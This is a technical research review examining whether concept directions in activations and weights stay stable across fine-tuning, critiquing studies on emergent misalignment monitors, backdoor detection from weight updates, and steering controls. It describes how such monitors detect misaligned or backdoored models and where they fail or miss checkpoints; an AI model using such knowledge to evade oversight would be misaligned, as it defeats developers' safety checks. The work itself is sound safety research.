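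Nabi acknowledges not having made the same measurement for directions unrelated to the task, without which we can't tell whether a low cosine reflects a change in this concept or a change in everything. A second measurement suggests that much of the change was general. The average cosine between a prompt's activations before and after GRPO was 0.99 in the first layer and 0.49 in the last, with a mean of 0.76 over all layers. The formula $s+(1-s)c$ gives 0.76 if a fixed common component made up $s = 56\%$ of the squared length and everything else had a cosine of $c = 0.453$ with its earlier value. In that case, the direction for reasoning and factual recall would have turned exactly as much as everything else that varies between prompts.

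The choice of prompts makes the result harder to interpret. In Nabi's first dataset, prompt length alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.99. Matching the two groups by length lowered this to 0.66, but the prompts' words alone still predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.99. The direction could therefore represent "this is a mathematics problem" as easily as "this requires reasoning". Some of the reasoning prompts also came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was the basis of the GRPO training. That training may have included some of the prompts Nabi used for measurement, which could change the model's activations on them more than on the factual questions.

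The study used only one trained checkpoint, which someone else had made and published, so it can't show when the direction turned or whether it would have kept turning. Nabi also used a custom implementation of the base model. If its weights were not the exact starting point of the GRPO run, some of the change would not come from reinforcement learning. This is worth checking because the drift is much larger than in Chopra's experiments, although the two studies used different models, training methods and token positions.

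Nabi's conclusion is appropriately limited to methods such as DiRL, which extracts a direction for reasoning before reinforcement learning and uses it as a fixed reference throughout. Such a method might improve training even if the direction moves, and Nabi didn't test that. But one can't assume that the reference still represents reasoning at the end of training.

### Tracking a model along fixed axes

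*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2026) extracts its trait directions only once, before fine-tuning, and then measures how far the model moves along them. The seven traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the paper contrasts system prompts that express it with ones that express its opposite, using 150 activations on each side.

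They then trained LoRA adapters for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some of the datasets were harmful, such as bad medical advice, and others were benign. Every 10 steps, they averaged the activations over 115 neutral prompts, subtracted the pre-fine-tuning average, and projected the difference onto the seven directions. This gave a drift vector of seven numbers for each checkpoint.

A principal component analysis of these vectors found one dominant axis, which explained 65.5% of the variance in an earlier version of the paper and 78.6% in the current one. Nghiem and colleagues pooled 48 vectors, one from the final checkpoint of each run, covering four models, four datasets and three random seeds. The share of variance therefore measures whether different runs ended up displaced along a similar line, and gives no information about the path that any run took. It is not comparable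 to the 61% that the first component of a random walk explains, because that figure applies to successive checkpoints of a single run.

They constructed a suitable null by replacing each run's change in activations with a random vector of the same length and projecting it onto the same seven trait directions. In 95% of 1,000 repetitions, the first axis explained less than 54.5% of the variance. The observed 78.6% is clearly higher. The null value is itself far above one seventh (14%) because the trait directions overlap. Across the four models, the average absolute cosine between two of them was about 0.34. If every pair had that cosine, after flipping signs where necessary, random drift would put about

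$$\frac{1+6\times0.34}{7}\approx 43\%$$

of its variance on the first axis. The small sample and the unequal lengths of the vectors can push the share higher. After correcting for the overlap, Nghiem and colleagues found that the first axis still explained 56.9%. This should not be compared with 54.5%, which belongs to the uncorrected directions. With the correction, random drift would on average spread evenly over the seven axes.

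Under their null, though, every direction in activation space is equally likely, whereas real fine-tuning probably favours directions in which activations already vary a lot. Runs could therefore share an axis even if they had nothing to do with misalignment. The benign runs suggest that this partly explains the shared axis. In LLaMA 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, training on mathematics moved the model along almost the same axis as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Distance alone doesn't distinguish benign training from training that causes misalignment either. Nghiem and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on dangerous and on harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In LLaMA and Qwen 2.5 7B, the harmless answers moved the model 72% and 65% as far as the dangerous ones. Yet across all four models, training on the harmless answers produced at most 0.46% misaligned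 responses, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for the dangerous ones.

All seven numbers together were much more informative. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the rate of misaligned responses from the drift vector. An estimate above 6% raised the alarm. They tested this monitor on 468 checkpoints from datasets held out from training, 217 of which had a misalignment rate above 6%. It missed 1.8% of those 217 and raised a false alarm on 2.0% of the rest, with an AUROC of 0.989 (0.990 in the earlier version). The same method missed 36.9% with seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% with seven random directions. These controls are good evidence that the choice of traits matters. However, the monitor gave little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, 16 triggered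 the alarm at the same checkpoint as the behaviour appeared, four triggered it earlier and four later.

The AUROC of 0.989 measures how well the monitor predicts misalignment, not whether the trait directions stayed stable. The random forest relies on harmful training shifting the activations recognisably relative to the original seven vectors, and it would work equally well if "harmlessness" had meanwhile moved to a different direction. Nghiem and colleagues also found cases where the fixed axes were not enough. A monitor they calibrated on runs from a clean model failed on runs that started from an already misaligned one, and recalibrating it did not make it reliable. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the AUROC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93, but at the original threshold the monitor missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints.

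### What re-extraction leaves undecided

Re-extracting a direction at successive checkpoints can show when it changed and in which layers. With more checkpoints and several concepts, as in Maruyama and Pace's study, it can also show whether different directions moved together. It is less useful for judging how much a given cosine matters. When Nghiem and colleagues reworded all their extraction prompts without changing the model, the cosine between the old and new trait directions averaged 0.88 and fell as low as 0.65. By that standard, SFT moved the evaluation direction in Olmo 3 32B (cosine 0.83) only a little further than rewording the prompts might have. The comparison is loose because the models and concepts differ, but a team could easily make it within one model.

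A low cosine also doesn't show whether the concept moved relative to everything else or the whole space rotated. Maruyama and Pace ask whether a single map between checkpoints could account for most of the changes they saw. To test this, one could fit such a map on unrelated prompts and apply it to the old direction before taking the cosine.

The studies of Olmo 3 and Qwen3-0.6B measured AUROC at each checkpoint with a direction from that same checkpoint. Also scoring the later checkpoint's activations with the earlier checkpoint's direction would show whether that direction still separates the classes, but not whether the model still uses it. This requires no new training or prompts.

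## Observations of weight-update directions during fine-tuning

Researchers can measure exactly how training changed a model's weights by subtracting one checkpoint of a run from another. Unlike activation directions, the resulting weight directions don't depend on the choice of prompts. However, it is hard to tell which part of the change matters for a given behaviour. Some researchers follow the weights step by step through a run, and others look only at the finished update.

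### A task that the model forgets and relearns

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested whether a task has a fixed direction in weight space. They needed a weight change that they knew mattered for the task, so they made a model forget a task and relearn it. They first trained a small transformer of about 500,000 parameters for 20,000 steps on four digit-sequence tasks, such as copying and sorting. They then trained it on only one of the tasks for another 10,000 steps, which lowered its accuracy on the worst-affected other task by 0.56 to 0.95. Finally, they trained it on the original mixture for up to 100 steps, which partly restored the lost task. The recovery displacement is the change in weights over this last phase.

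They compared this displacement with a task subspace. At a given checkpoint, they computed the gradient $g_i$ of the task's loss on each of $m$ minibatches (small random batches of training examples) and took the leading $r$ eigenvectors of

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m g_i g_i^\top .$$

The gradients had an effective rank of only 2 to 8, so at any one checkpoint a task did correspond to a few directions.

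During recovery, those directions changed quickly. The subspace's overlap with its own starting position fell from 1.0 to between 0.12 and 0.17 within 100 steps. Two random subspaces would overlap by about 0.00006, so the later subspace still had far more in common with the first than chance would produce. But the subspaces of different tasks, measured before any forgetting, also overlapped by 0.11 on average. After 100 steps, a task's subspace therefore resembled its earlier self only slightly more than it had resembled another task's subspace. (The comparison between tasks used a weighted overlap, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.)

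Estimation error may explain part of the drop. The starting value is 1.0 because it comes from comparing one estimate with itself, while each later value comes from comparing two separate estimates. Suppose $r=16$ and the minibatches determine only 4 of the 16 directions well. Two estimates from different minibatches at the same checkpoint would then overlap by about $4/16=0.25$, even though the model had not changed. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko don't report such a repeat estimate, which would have provided a noise ceiling.

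They also tested whether the starting subspace was enough to relearn the task by repeating the recovery with only the part of each gradient that lay inside the subspace. Accuracy on the lost task reached 0.10, compared with 0.30 for unrestricted training. It reached 0.07 when they used the subspace from before the forgetting. This supports their view that no fixed task subspace contains the recovery.

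However, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko got nearly the opposite result when they repeated the test with LoRA adapters on two small language models, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2. Training restricted to the starting subspace reached an accuracy of 0.090, and unrestricted training reached 0.098. They set this result aside because restricting gradient descent changes the path it takes. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the result from the small transformer. The LoRA result suggests that a model can relearn a task inside a subspace that contains little of the path ordinary training would take.

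### What the first ten steps contain

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also measured how much of the recovery displacement's squared length lay inside each subspace on the adapters. They did six recovery runs of 50 steps each, with three random seeds for each model. The task subspace at the start of recovery contained about 15% of the squared length, and the one from before the forgetting contained about 2%. The subspace spanned by the first 10 recovery steps contained about 77%. They conclude that the useful directions follow the path of training and do not stay in a fixed plane.

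The 77% should be compared with a baseline well above zero, because the displacement includes the first 10 steps. If the 50 steps were a random walk with steps of equal length, the subspace would contain all of its own 10 steps and almost nothing of the other 40, so its share would be $10/50 = 20\%$. If the step length fell linearly to zero over the run, the share would be 49%. This overlap doesn't raise the task subspace's share, because its gradients predate the first recovery step.

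A share of 77% is still high enough to suggest that the later steps had something in common with the first ten. But it doesn't show that the direction moved. Suppose every step is the sum of a constant drift and independent noise, and let $q$ be the squared length of the drift divided by that of the noise. The first $k$ of $T$ steps then contain a share of

$$\frac kT\cdot\frac{1+Tq}{1+kq}.$$

When $q=1/4$, meaning the noise is twice as long as the drift, the formula matches the 10-step value that Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko report and comes close to their other two values.

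| Steps in the subspace | Share they measured | Random walk | Fixed drift plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 10% | 60% |
| 10 | 75–77% | 20% | 77% |
| 20 | 87–90% | 40% | 90% |

So a single fixed direction, obscured by noise at every step, would produce nearly the same results. Evidence that the direction moves has to come from the task subspaces, and that evidence has the problems described above.

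Scoring the first 10 steps only against the remaining 40 would be an improvement. A random walk would then give a share near 0, and the fixed drift in the table would give 65%. Comparing separate blocks of 10 steps could show whether the direction moves. Under a fixed drift with $q=1/4$, any two blocks would have a cosine of about 0.71, regardless of the distance between them. If the direction turned steadily, the cosine would fall as that distance grew.

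Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko checked that the early steps contain directions that affect behaviour. They drew random weight changes of a fixed length from each subspace and kept the one that most improved the lost task. The best change from the first 10 steps raised accuracy by 0.165 on average, compared with 0.023 for the best change from the task subspace. Across about 1,200 such changes, those with a higher cosine with the recovery displacement tended to help more (a correlation of 0.52). They applied every change to the forgotten checkpoint, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same directions would still help later in training.

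### Why gradient descent changes direction

A weight direction can turn even when the training objective stays exactly the same. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko show this for a quadratic loss with a constant Hessian $H$, the matrix of its second derivatives. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the gradient and the weights as follows:

$$g_t=(I-\eta H)^t g_0,\qquad \theta_T-\theta_0=-\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}g_t .$$

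The displacement lies in the Krylov subspace spanned by $g_0, Hg_0,\dots,H^{T-1}g_0$. The gradient keeps its direction only if $Hg_0$ is a multiple of $g_0$.

For example, let the curvature be 10 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with $\eta=0.05$ and $g_0=(1,1)$. Each step multiplies the gradient's first coordinate by 0.5 and its second by 0.95. After 10 steps the gradient is about $(0.001,\,0.60)$, which is about 45 degrees from its initial direction. The weights move down the steep slope first and then continue along the shallow one. Someone who saw only the rotation might think the model had begun to learn something different.

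The argument rules out a fixed direction, but not a fixed low-dimensional subspace. In the example, the whole path lies in the plane of the two coordinates. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko say that a deep network won't have a small subspace of this kind, but the lemma doesn't prove that.

The lemma also explains only a little of the observed recovery. For the adapters, the span of $g$, $Hg$, $H^2g$ and $H^3g$ contained about 11% of the recovery displacement. Differences between minibatches, or changes in $H$ during recovery, may have shaped the path more than the lemma's mechanism did.

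### Larger models

The evidence for low-dimensional task subspaces is weaker in larger models. A few dozen gradients can span at most a few dozen dimensions, so a small estimated rank may only reflect a small sample. As a control, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko replaced each gradient with a random vector of the same length and repeated the estimate. For one group of weights in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the real gradients had a clearly lower rank than the random vectors, but in the 7-billion-parameter version the two ranks were almost the same. They therefore have no evidence of a distinct task subspace at the larger size and can't say whether one persists.

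In the half-billion-parameter version, the cosine between one gradient step's activation shift and a steering vector peaked at 0.58, at layers 19 and 20, with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. At $10^{-3}$ the cosine fell sharply, presumably because the step was too large for the first-order approximation. The steering vector came from 80 labelled pairs of true and false statements, while the gradient step used no such pairs. Adding the gradient step's shift to the unmodified model's activations raised accuracy on held-out questions by up to 10 percentage points.

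This is good evidence that a weight direction and an activation direction can correspond at one checkpoint, but not that either persists across checkpoints. Repeating the measurement throughout a training run could show whether the activation shift stays the same while the weight direction changes.

Nadaf measured how strongly the first fine-tuning step points towards misaligned answers and tested whether this predicts the effect of later training. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and measured how far the model's preference had moved at six checkpoints for 75 groups of prompts. The predicted and measured shifts had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, and the slope was almost the same at step 20 and step 375.

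Nadaf attributes most of the correlation to some prompts being easier to move than others, rather than to a direction fixed from the first step. Both insecure code and the same code framed as teaching material raised the preference on average. The constant slope also suggests that most of the predictable movement had happened by step 20. In three finished misaligned models, the cumulative updates pointed towards misaligned answers 5 to 7 times less strongly than the first step on insecure code did. This could mean that updates turn away from that direction during training, but other researchers had trained those models on different data, so the comparison doesn't follow a single run.

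### The dispute over sudden rotation

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a rank-1 LoRA adapter and reported that the direction of the adapter's weights changed suddenly during training. They tracked the adapter's local cosine and linked a peak in this measure to the point at which broad misbehaviour began. If this pattern were general, a developer could detect the onset of misalignment from the weights alone, without knowing which prompts would reveal it.

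Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, for about 700 steps each, and also tried the opposite order. They used a single rank-1 adapter and, separately, rank-32 adapters on all the target matrices. The rank-1 adapter's local cosine peaked around step 200 of the first phase. In the later phases, the local cosine rose and fell repeatedly instead of peaking once, whether the data were risky or safe, and the swings grew from phase to phase. They concluded that the measure did not track misalignment.

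They compared the peak in the rank-1 run with misalignment rates from the rank-32 run and reported that the two did not match. But the runs used different learning rates, so misbehaviour may have begun at different steps. They had also measured misalignment in the rank-1 run, which would have been a better comparison. In addition, models that had returned to safe behaviour resisted a second round of risky training. The safe answers in the training data happened to be longer than the risky ones, and the resistance disappeared once the lengths matched.

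Nadaf objects that Rao and colleagues report no repeated seeds, null model or significance test, and that the three panels they compare have different vertical scales. Nadaf also points out that an adapter's path can't show how the model represents misalignment. The statistical objections are correct, even though Nadaf is not a neutral critic. Nadaf's own study uses models published by Turner and colleagues and argues that misalignment has a stable basis in the activations.

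A peak near the onset of misbehaviour could be a coincidence. In a phase of 700 steps, one randomly placed peak has about a 7% chance of falling within 25 steps of the onset. With five peaks, the chance that at least one does is about 30%. A single run therefore can't settle whether peaks and misbehaviour tend to occur together. Researchers could settle this by running several seeds and comparing the observed distances between peaks and onsets with the distances they get after shifting the peaks at random.

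### How slowing down can look like turning

Even a reproducible peak would not have to be a turn. Suppose the weights move in a straight line, covering a distance $a$ between one compared checkpoint and the next, and each checkpoint also contains independent noise with an average squared length of $\sigma^2$. With $u$ the unit vector along the line, the two displacements in the local cosine are

$$-a\,u+\varepsilon_{t-k}-\varepsilon_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad a\,u+\varepsilon_{t+k}-\varepsilon_t .$$

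This adds steady movement to the earlier case of jitter around a fixed point. The dot product now averages $\sigma^2-a^2$ and each squared length averages $a^2+2\sigma^2$, so the local cosine is about

$$c_t\approx\frac{\sigma^2-a^2}{a^2+2\sigma^2}.$$

It depends on how fast the weights move relative to the noise, although the path never bends.

| Distance $a$ between compared checkpoints | Local cosine | Local cosine with a window ten times as wide |
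|---|---|---|
| $4\sigma$ | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| $2\sigma$ | −0.50 | −0.99 |
| $\sigma$ | 0 | −0.97 |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 0.33 | −0.89 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An adapter that slows from $4\sigma$ to $0.5\sigma$ and then speeds up again produces a peak that rises from −0.83 to 0.33. This might happen when the loss plateaus and later falls again. If the noise accumulates like a random walk, with an average squared length of $s^2$ per window, the formula becomes $-a^2/(a^2+s^2)$. Slowing down then still produces a peak, but the peak cannot rise above 0.

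The minimum displacement of 0.0035 that Rao and colleagues required doesn't prevent this, because noise alone produces displacements of about $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above roughly 0.0025, most displacements will pass the threshold even when the weights have stopped making progress.

A wider window can separate the two explanations. On a straight path, a window ten times as wide makes $a$ ten times as large and leaves $\sigma$ unchanged, so the local cosine returns towards −1, as the last column shows. After a lasting right-angle turn, it stays near 0. It also helps to plot the average squared length $L$ of the displacements. If the path is straight, the formula implies

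$$a^2=\frac{L(1-2c_t)}3,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{L(1+c_t)}3 .$$

During a slowdown, the estimate of $a^2$ falls while the estimate of $\sigma^2$ stays about the same. At a right-angle turn with $a=4\sigma$, the estimate of $\sigma^2$ would jump to more than six times its true value. Rao and colleagues saved a checkpoint every five steps, which is often enough to check for both.

### Vectors from finished updates

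Other researchers use only the finished update. *Watch the Weights* takes the 20 leading output-side singular vectors from each of two weight matrices per layer. It records the range of cosines between these vectors and the model's activations during ordinary conversations, then flags any text whose cosines fall outside that range. The main test was on models with a backdoor, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger.

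The method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered prompts in fully fine-tuned models and 99.7% in models trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. In models trained with LoRA, it flagged at least 97% of triggered prompts for four kinds of trigger but only 27% for a fifth. The false alarm rate stayed below 1%.

Some of these models were checkpoints from the same runs, saved every 100 steps. The backdoors matured around step 250, but at step 100 the method already flagged every triggered prompt for two of the three kinds of trigger. In one run with the third kind, it flagged 84% at step 100 and 100% at step 300. The weights had apparently begun to respond to the trigger before the backdoor was complete. However, the vectors came from each checkpoint's own update, much as a refit probe comes from each checkpoint's own activations, so detection could be perfect at steps 100 and 500 even if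 the vectors had nothing in common. Applying the vectors from step 100 to the model at step 500 would test whether they had persisted.

The input side of a weight update may be more stable than the output side. *Watch the Weights* points out that if training adjusts a matrix repeatedly on the same input $z$, every step adds some vector times $z^\top$. The total update is then $bz^\top$, where $b$ is the sum of those vectors. The input side stays fixed, while $b$ can change direction as the gradient changes. A backdoor whose trigger appears in many training examples may approximate this case if the earlier layers barely change.

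The procedure carried over to other training methods because it starts again from each model's own update and is calibrated on that model. For the same reason, it doesn't need models from separate runs to share any vectors. It worked on three fully fine-tuned models for each kind of trigger, with different trigger words in each. It also depends on clean training data. With an earlier dataset that left the fully fine-tuned models incoherent, it flagged only 38% of prompts for one kind of trigger and 47% for another.

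A contrastive weight vector is meant for reuse on other runs. To make one, researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on examples of a trait and another copy on examples of its opposite, then subtract the second set of weights from the first. If the two updates are $s+d$ and $s-d$, where $s$ is what both fine-tunes learned about format or topic, the subtraction cancels $s$ and leaves $2d$. Researchers can then take the cosine between this vector and the update from a different run.

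Vectors for "evil" behaviour mostly separated updates that cause emergent misalignment from control updates, with a few exceptions. This is evidence that a component of the update recurs across runs. The comparison used weights from before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show when the component appeared or whether it then stayed the same. One could test this by taking the cosine between the vector and successive increments of the update. The threshold for a meaningful cosine should come from control fine-tunes, because separate LoRA adapters have cosines near zero even when they learn related things. This kind of monitoring worked better with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and the tests don't establish whether the vectors would work for reinforcement learning. A weight-based monitor can also miss a change in behaviour. Glass and colleagues found that fine-tuning had undone only 0.4%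 of their weight edits on average, even though much of the old behaviour had returned.

### Thirty-eight adapters

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested whether an adapter's weights reveal what it was trained to do. Paul fixed the hypotheses and success criteria in advance and produced 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten were healthy adapters from supervised fine-tuning with different seeds. Most of the harmful ones came from DPO with the preferences reversed, so that the model learned to prefer either the more harmful or the less helpful answer. Paul built ten more directly from steering vectors, without training. The remaining four came from an earlier pilot.

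A classifier used the size and shape of each update and the cosines between the update's leading singular vectors and those of an average healthy adapter. It perfectly separated healthy from harmful adapters and every pair of categories, although the test sets held only 2 to 5 adapters per category. The cosines had by far the largest weights in the classifier. In a principal component analysis of the DPO updates, the first component explained 20.6% of the variance, perfectly separated the two objectives, and had almost no correlation with the number of training steps (−0.06).

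Paul takes this to mean that the objective has its own direction, however long training lasts. But all the DPO adapters used the same random seed, and each objective had its own 200 training examples. An adapter trained for 1,000 steps may have repeated much of the path of one trained for 300 steps on the same data. That shared path alone would then make adapters with the same objective similar, even if the path were a random walk.

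The correlation with training length could also be low because Paul pools the two groups. If longer training moves one group further in the positive direction and the other further in the negative direction, the trends cancel in the pooled data. Training several adapters per objective, with different seeds and different samples of the same preference data, would show whether the direction recurs.

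The healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning and the harmful ones from DPO, so the comparison confounds the objective with the training method. The classifier may have learned to recognise DPO. Consistent with this, it scored every adapter built from steering vectors below every DPO adapter, for an AUROC of 0.00. Paul reasonably concludes that a monitor needs separate calibration for each method, but the steering-vector adapters made the model produce incoherent text at every strength tested, so they are a poor substitute for another working training method. DPO adapters trained on unaltered preferences would be a more useful control.

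Paul also compared singular vectors of the updates with probes for the training objective and found a maximum absolute cosine of about 0.10. Paul takes this to mean that weights and activations carry the information separately. But the probes lie in the residual stream, while the output-side singular vectors of the query matrix lie in the query space, which has its own coordinates. Their cosine would be close to zero even if the update and the probe were closely related. The comparison should have used the input-side singular vectors.

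Activation shifts give clearer evidence of similarity between runs. Nadaf compared the shifts in three models that Turner and colleagues had trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. After removing a common background component, Nadaf measured a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters matched to the real ones. Because the random adapters are untrained, this control can't show whether the similarity is specific to misalignment. Adapters trained with the same recipe on good advice about the same three subjects could show this.

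## Interventions with matched controls

To test whether a direction found at checkpoint $s$ still affects what the model does at a later checkpoint $t$, a team adds it to the activations at $t$ or projects it out, then measures the behaviour. Cosines between activation directions or weight updates don't show this causal stability. The team also has to run the same intervention with a direction that lacks the claimed meaning, because a strong enough push in almost any direction changes a model's answers.

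### The checkpoint transfer table

Suppose the behaviour is refusal and the intervention is steering. Let $b_t(u)$ be the refusal rate at checkpoint $t$ when the team adds the unit vector $u$ at a fixed strength, and let $\bar b_t$ be the average refusal rate over a set of matched controls. The effect of the direction from checkpoint $s$ is

$$E(s,t)=b_t(u_s)-\bar b_t ,$$

and the transfer ratio compares it with the effect of checkpoint $t$'s own direction:

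$$R(s,t)=\frac{E(s,t)}{E(t,t)} .$$

The table below is an invented example. Each cell gives the effect in percentage points, followed by the transfer ratio.

| Direction from | Applied at step 100 | Applied at step 200 | Applied at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 20 (1.00) | 24 (0.80) | 12 (0.30) |
| Step 200 | 15 (0.75) | 30 (1.00) | 32 (0.80) |
| Step 400 | 4 (0.20) | 21 (0.70) | 40 (1.00) |

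The direction from step 100 raises refusal by 20 points at its own checkpoint and by 24 points at step 200, where the model is easier to steer in general. The step 200 model's own direction raises refusal by 30 points, so the older direction is only 80% as effective there, despite its larger raw effect. Dividing each effect in a column by the effect of that checkpoint's own direction removes differences in how easily the checkpoints can be steered.

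The ratio is also less sensitive to estimation error than a cosine. Suppose the effect of steering is proportional to the cosine between the estimated direction and the one that drives the behaviour, and the errors themselves have no effect. Noise then multiplies the numerator by $\sqrt{r_s}$ and the denominator by $\sqrt{r_t}$, where $r_s$ and $r_t$ are the reliabilities at the two checkpoints. These factors cancel when the reliabilities are equal, whereas noise would multiply a cosine between the two directions by $\sqrt{r_sr_t}$.

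Dividing a transferred direction's effect by the effect of the checkpoint's own direction gives a useless ratio when the denominator is small relative to its standard error. If the checkpoint's own direction raises refusal by 5 points with a standard error of 4, a transferred effect of 3 points could correspond to almost any ratio. Nadaf reports a ratio only when the confidence interval of its denominator excludes zero, and that rule is sensible here too.

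The team should choose one steering strength for each column and use it for every direction in that column. It should also keep the layer fixed. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) tracked difference-of-means directions for 17 concepts through the layers of 29 models. The absolute cosine between a concept's directions at the first and last layers of the region around a peak in its separation averaged only 0.285, although estimation error alone would have left it at about 0.97. A direction from checkpoint $s$ could therefore fail at checkpoint $t$ just because the team applied it at the wrong layer.

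In their steering check on Olmo 3, Maruyama and Pace applied directions from several checkpoints to a single recipient, which corresponds to one column of a transfer table.

### Which explanation each control removes

| Matched control | Rival explanation it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal norm | Any push of this size changes the behaviour | The real direction may matter only because activations vary a lot along it |
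| Random subspace of equal rank | Removing any $r$ dimensions changes the behaviour | The same, because a random subspace contains little of the activations |
| Direction matched in activation variance | Removing this much variation is enough | The effect may come from the prompts' wording or format |
| Shuffled-label direction | Any contrast between these prompts has the effect | The effect may come from whatever else differs between the two groups |
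| Direction for an unrelated concept | Any meaningful direction has the effect | The two concepts may be related after all |
| Reversed sign | The intervention disrupts the model whichever way it pushes | Floors and ceilings can hide a real reversal |
| Update from unrelated fine-tuning | Any fine-tuning shifts the model this way | The two fine-tunes may also differ in data, length or method |

Reversing the sign of the steering vector takes little extra work and is often informative. Let $E(+)$ and $E(-)$ be the changes from the unsteered model when the team adds $u$ and $-u$ at the same strength. The part of the effect that depends on the sign is $[E(+)-E(-)]/2$, and the part that doesn't is $[E(+)+E(-)]/2$. If adding the vector raises the share of misaligned answers by 20 points and subtracting it raises the share by 12, only 4 points depend on the sign. The other 16 probably come from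 damage to the model. This control works only if the behaviour can both rise and fall from its starting level. A model that almost never gives misaligned answers can't give many fewer when someone subtracts the vector. The control also can't be used with ablation, because ablating $u$ and ablating $-u$ are the same operation.

Shuffled-label directions need more care in interventions than in cosine comparisons. Luo and colleagues found that these directions often contain much of the real direction. If a shuffled direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the real one, it should have roughly half the real effect, even though its labels are meaningless. Flipping exactly half the labels reduces this overlap here too.

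The controls must go through the same selection as the tested direction. If the team tries 20 layers and keeps the one where the tested direction has the largest effect, it should try the same 20 layers for each control and keep the one with the largest effect. It should also repeat the controls at every recipient checkpoint, because a later checkpoint may be easier to disrupt.

### Why a random ablation is weak

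Projecting out a unit vector $u$ removes the variance $u^\top\Sigma u$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For a random $u$ in $d$ dimensions, the average of $uu^\top$ is $I/d$, so the average variance removed is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{d},$$

which is $1/d$ of the total. In 5,120 dimensions this is 0.02%, and a random subspace of rank 8 removes 0.16%. The model hardly notices. A concept direction usually lies where the activations vary more, so its ablation removes more of them, whatever it means.

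Henry ablated the concept direction and then ten random directions in each of 472 combinations of concept and model. Ablating the concept direction reduced the separation between the two classes of activations by 66.3% on average, while ablating the random directions reduced it by 0.07%. The median ratio was 2,552, but Henry says the ratio is "not a calibrated effect size". A 60% reduction is about 300 times a baseline of $1/d$ in a model with 512 dimensions and about 3,000 times the baseline in one with 5,120. Across the 29 models, the measured ratio grew almost exactly in proportion to width.

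The concept direction had a larger effect than any of the ten random directions in all 472 combinations. This comparison doesn't depend on width, so it is better evidence than the ratio. However, Henry left out 21 combinations in which ablating the concept direction didn't reduce separation. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to about 96%. The experiment also measured only separation in the activations, so it doesn't show that the model's answers changed.

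A better control removes about as much variance as the tested direction. One option is to draw $z$ from a standard normal distribution and scale $\Sigma^{1/2}z$ to unit length. Ablating this direction removes about $1/d_{\text{eff}}$ of the variance, where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective dimension of the activations. At $d_{\text{eff}}=50$ this is 2%, a hundred times as much as a fully random direction removes in 5,120 dimensions. If the tested direction carries even more variance, the team can draw directions from the span of the leading principal components and keep those with about the same variance. Ablation also removes the average component along $u$, so it helps to match the mean of $(u^\top h)^2$ as well as the variance.

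In another of Henry's controls, matching layers by depth removed an apparent advantage of ablating a direction after it has stopped rotating. Henry compared ablation just after each region around a separation peak with ablation at the peak itself, and the later site was more effective in 341 of 493 combinations (69%). But the later site was also closer to the final layer, where Henry measured separation. Compared with control layers at a similar depth, it was more effective in only 53% of combinations, which is indistinguishable from chance.

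### How many controls are enough

If the tested direction were no different from the controls, its effect would be equally likely to take any rank among the $m+1$ effects. When $k$ of the $m$ controls have an effect at least as large, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{k+1}{m+1} .$$

As with shuffled labels, the smallest possible p-value with $m$ controls is $1/(m+1)$. This is 0.09 for ten controls, as Henry notes, and 0.015 for 64. Testing all six off-diagonal cells of the invented table with an overall error rate of 5% requires $p\le 0.0083$ in each cell under a Bonferroni correction, which takes at least 119 controls. All cells in a column can share the same random directions, because those cells use the same model.

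*Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) studies attention sinks, the tendency of a transformer to direct much of its attention to the first token. Yang and Song changed the singular values of one layer's activation matrix and compared the effect on later attention with that of norm-matched controls, which were random changes of the same size. Their p-values of 0.0308 and 0.0462 equal $2/65$ and $3/65$ after rounding, as they would if one and two of 64 random changes, respectively, had done at least as well.

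The same procedure for choosing the change weakened later attention sinks in two models and strengthened them in a third, so a transfer table should report the sign of each effect. Yang and Song also found that a change could keep its size in later layers while its direction rotated. Two interventions with equal norms at one layer may therefore differ considerably by the time they affect the output.

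### The persona subspace

Nadaf ran some of the most extensive interventions on a direction extracted before fine-tuning. Nadaf took the persona subspace from the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and fixed it before producing any misaligned model. A judge model scored the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the activations on every forward pass during fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%. Projecting out a random subspace of the same rank at the same layers gave 27.5%. The persona subspace also overlaps with a direction associated with the model's usual assistant behaviour, so the projection might have worked by disturbing that behaviour. However, the rate was still 0.0% when Nadaf removed the overlap first.

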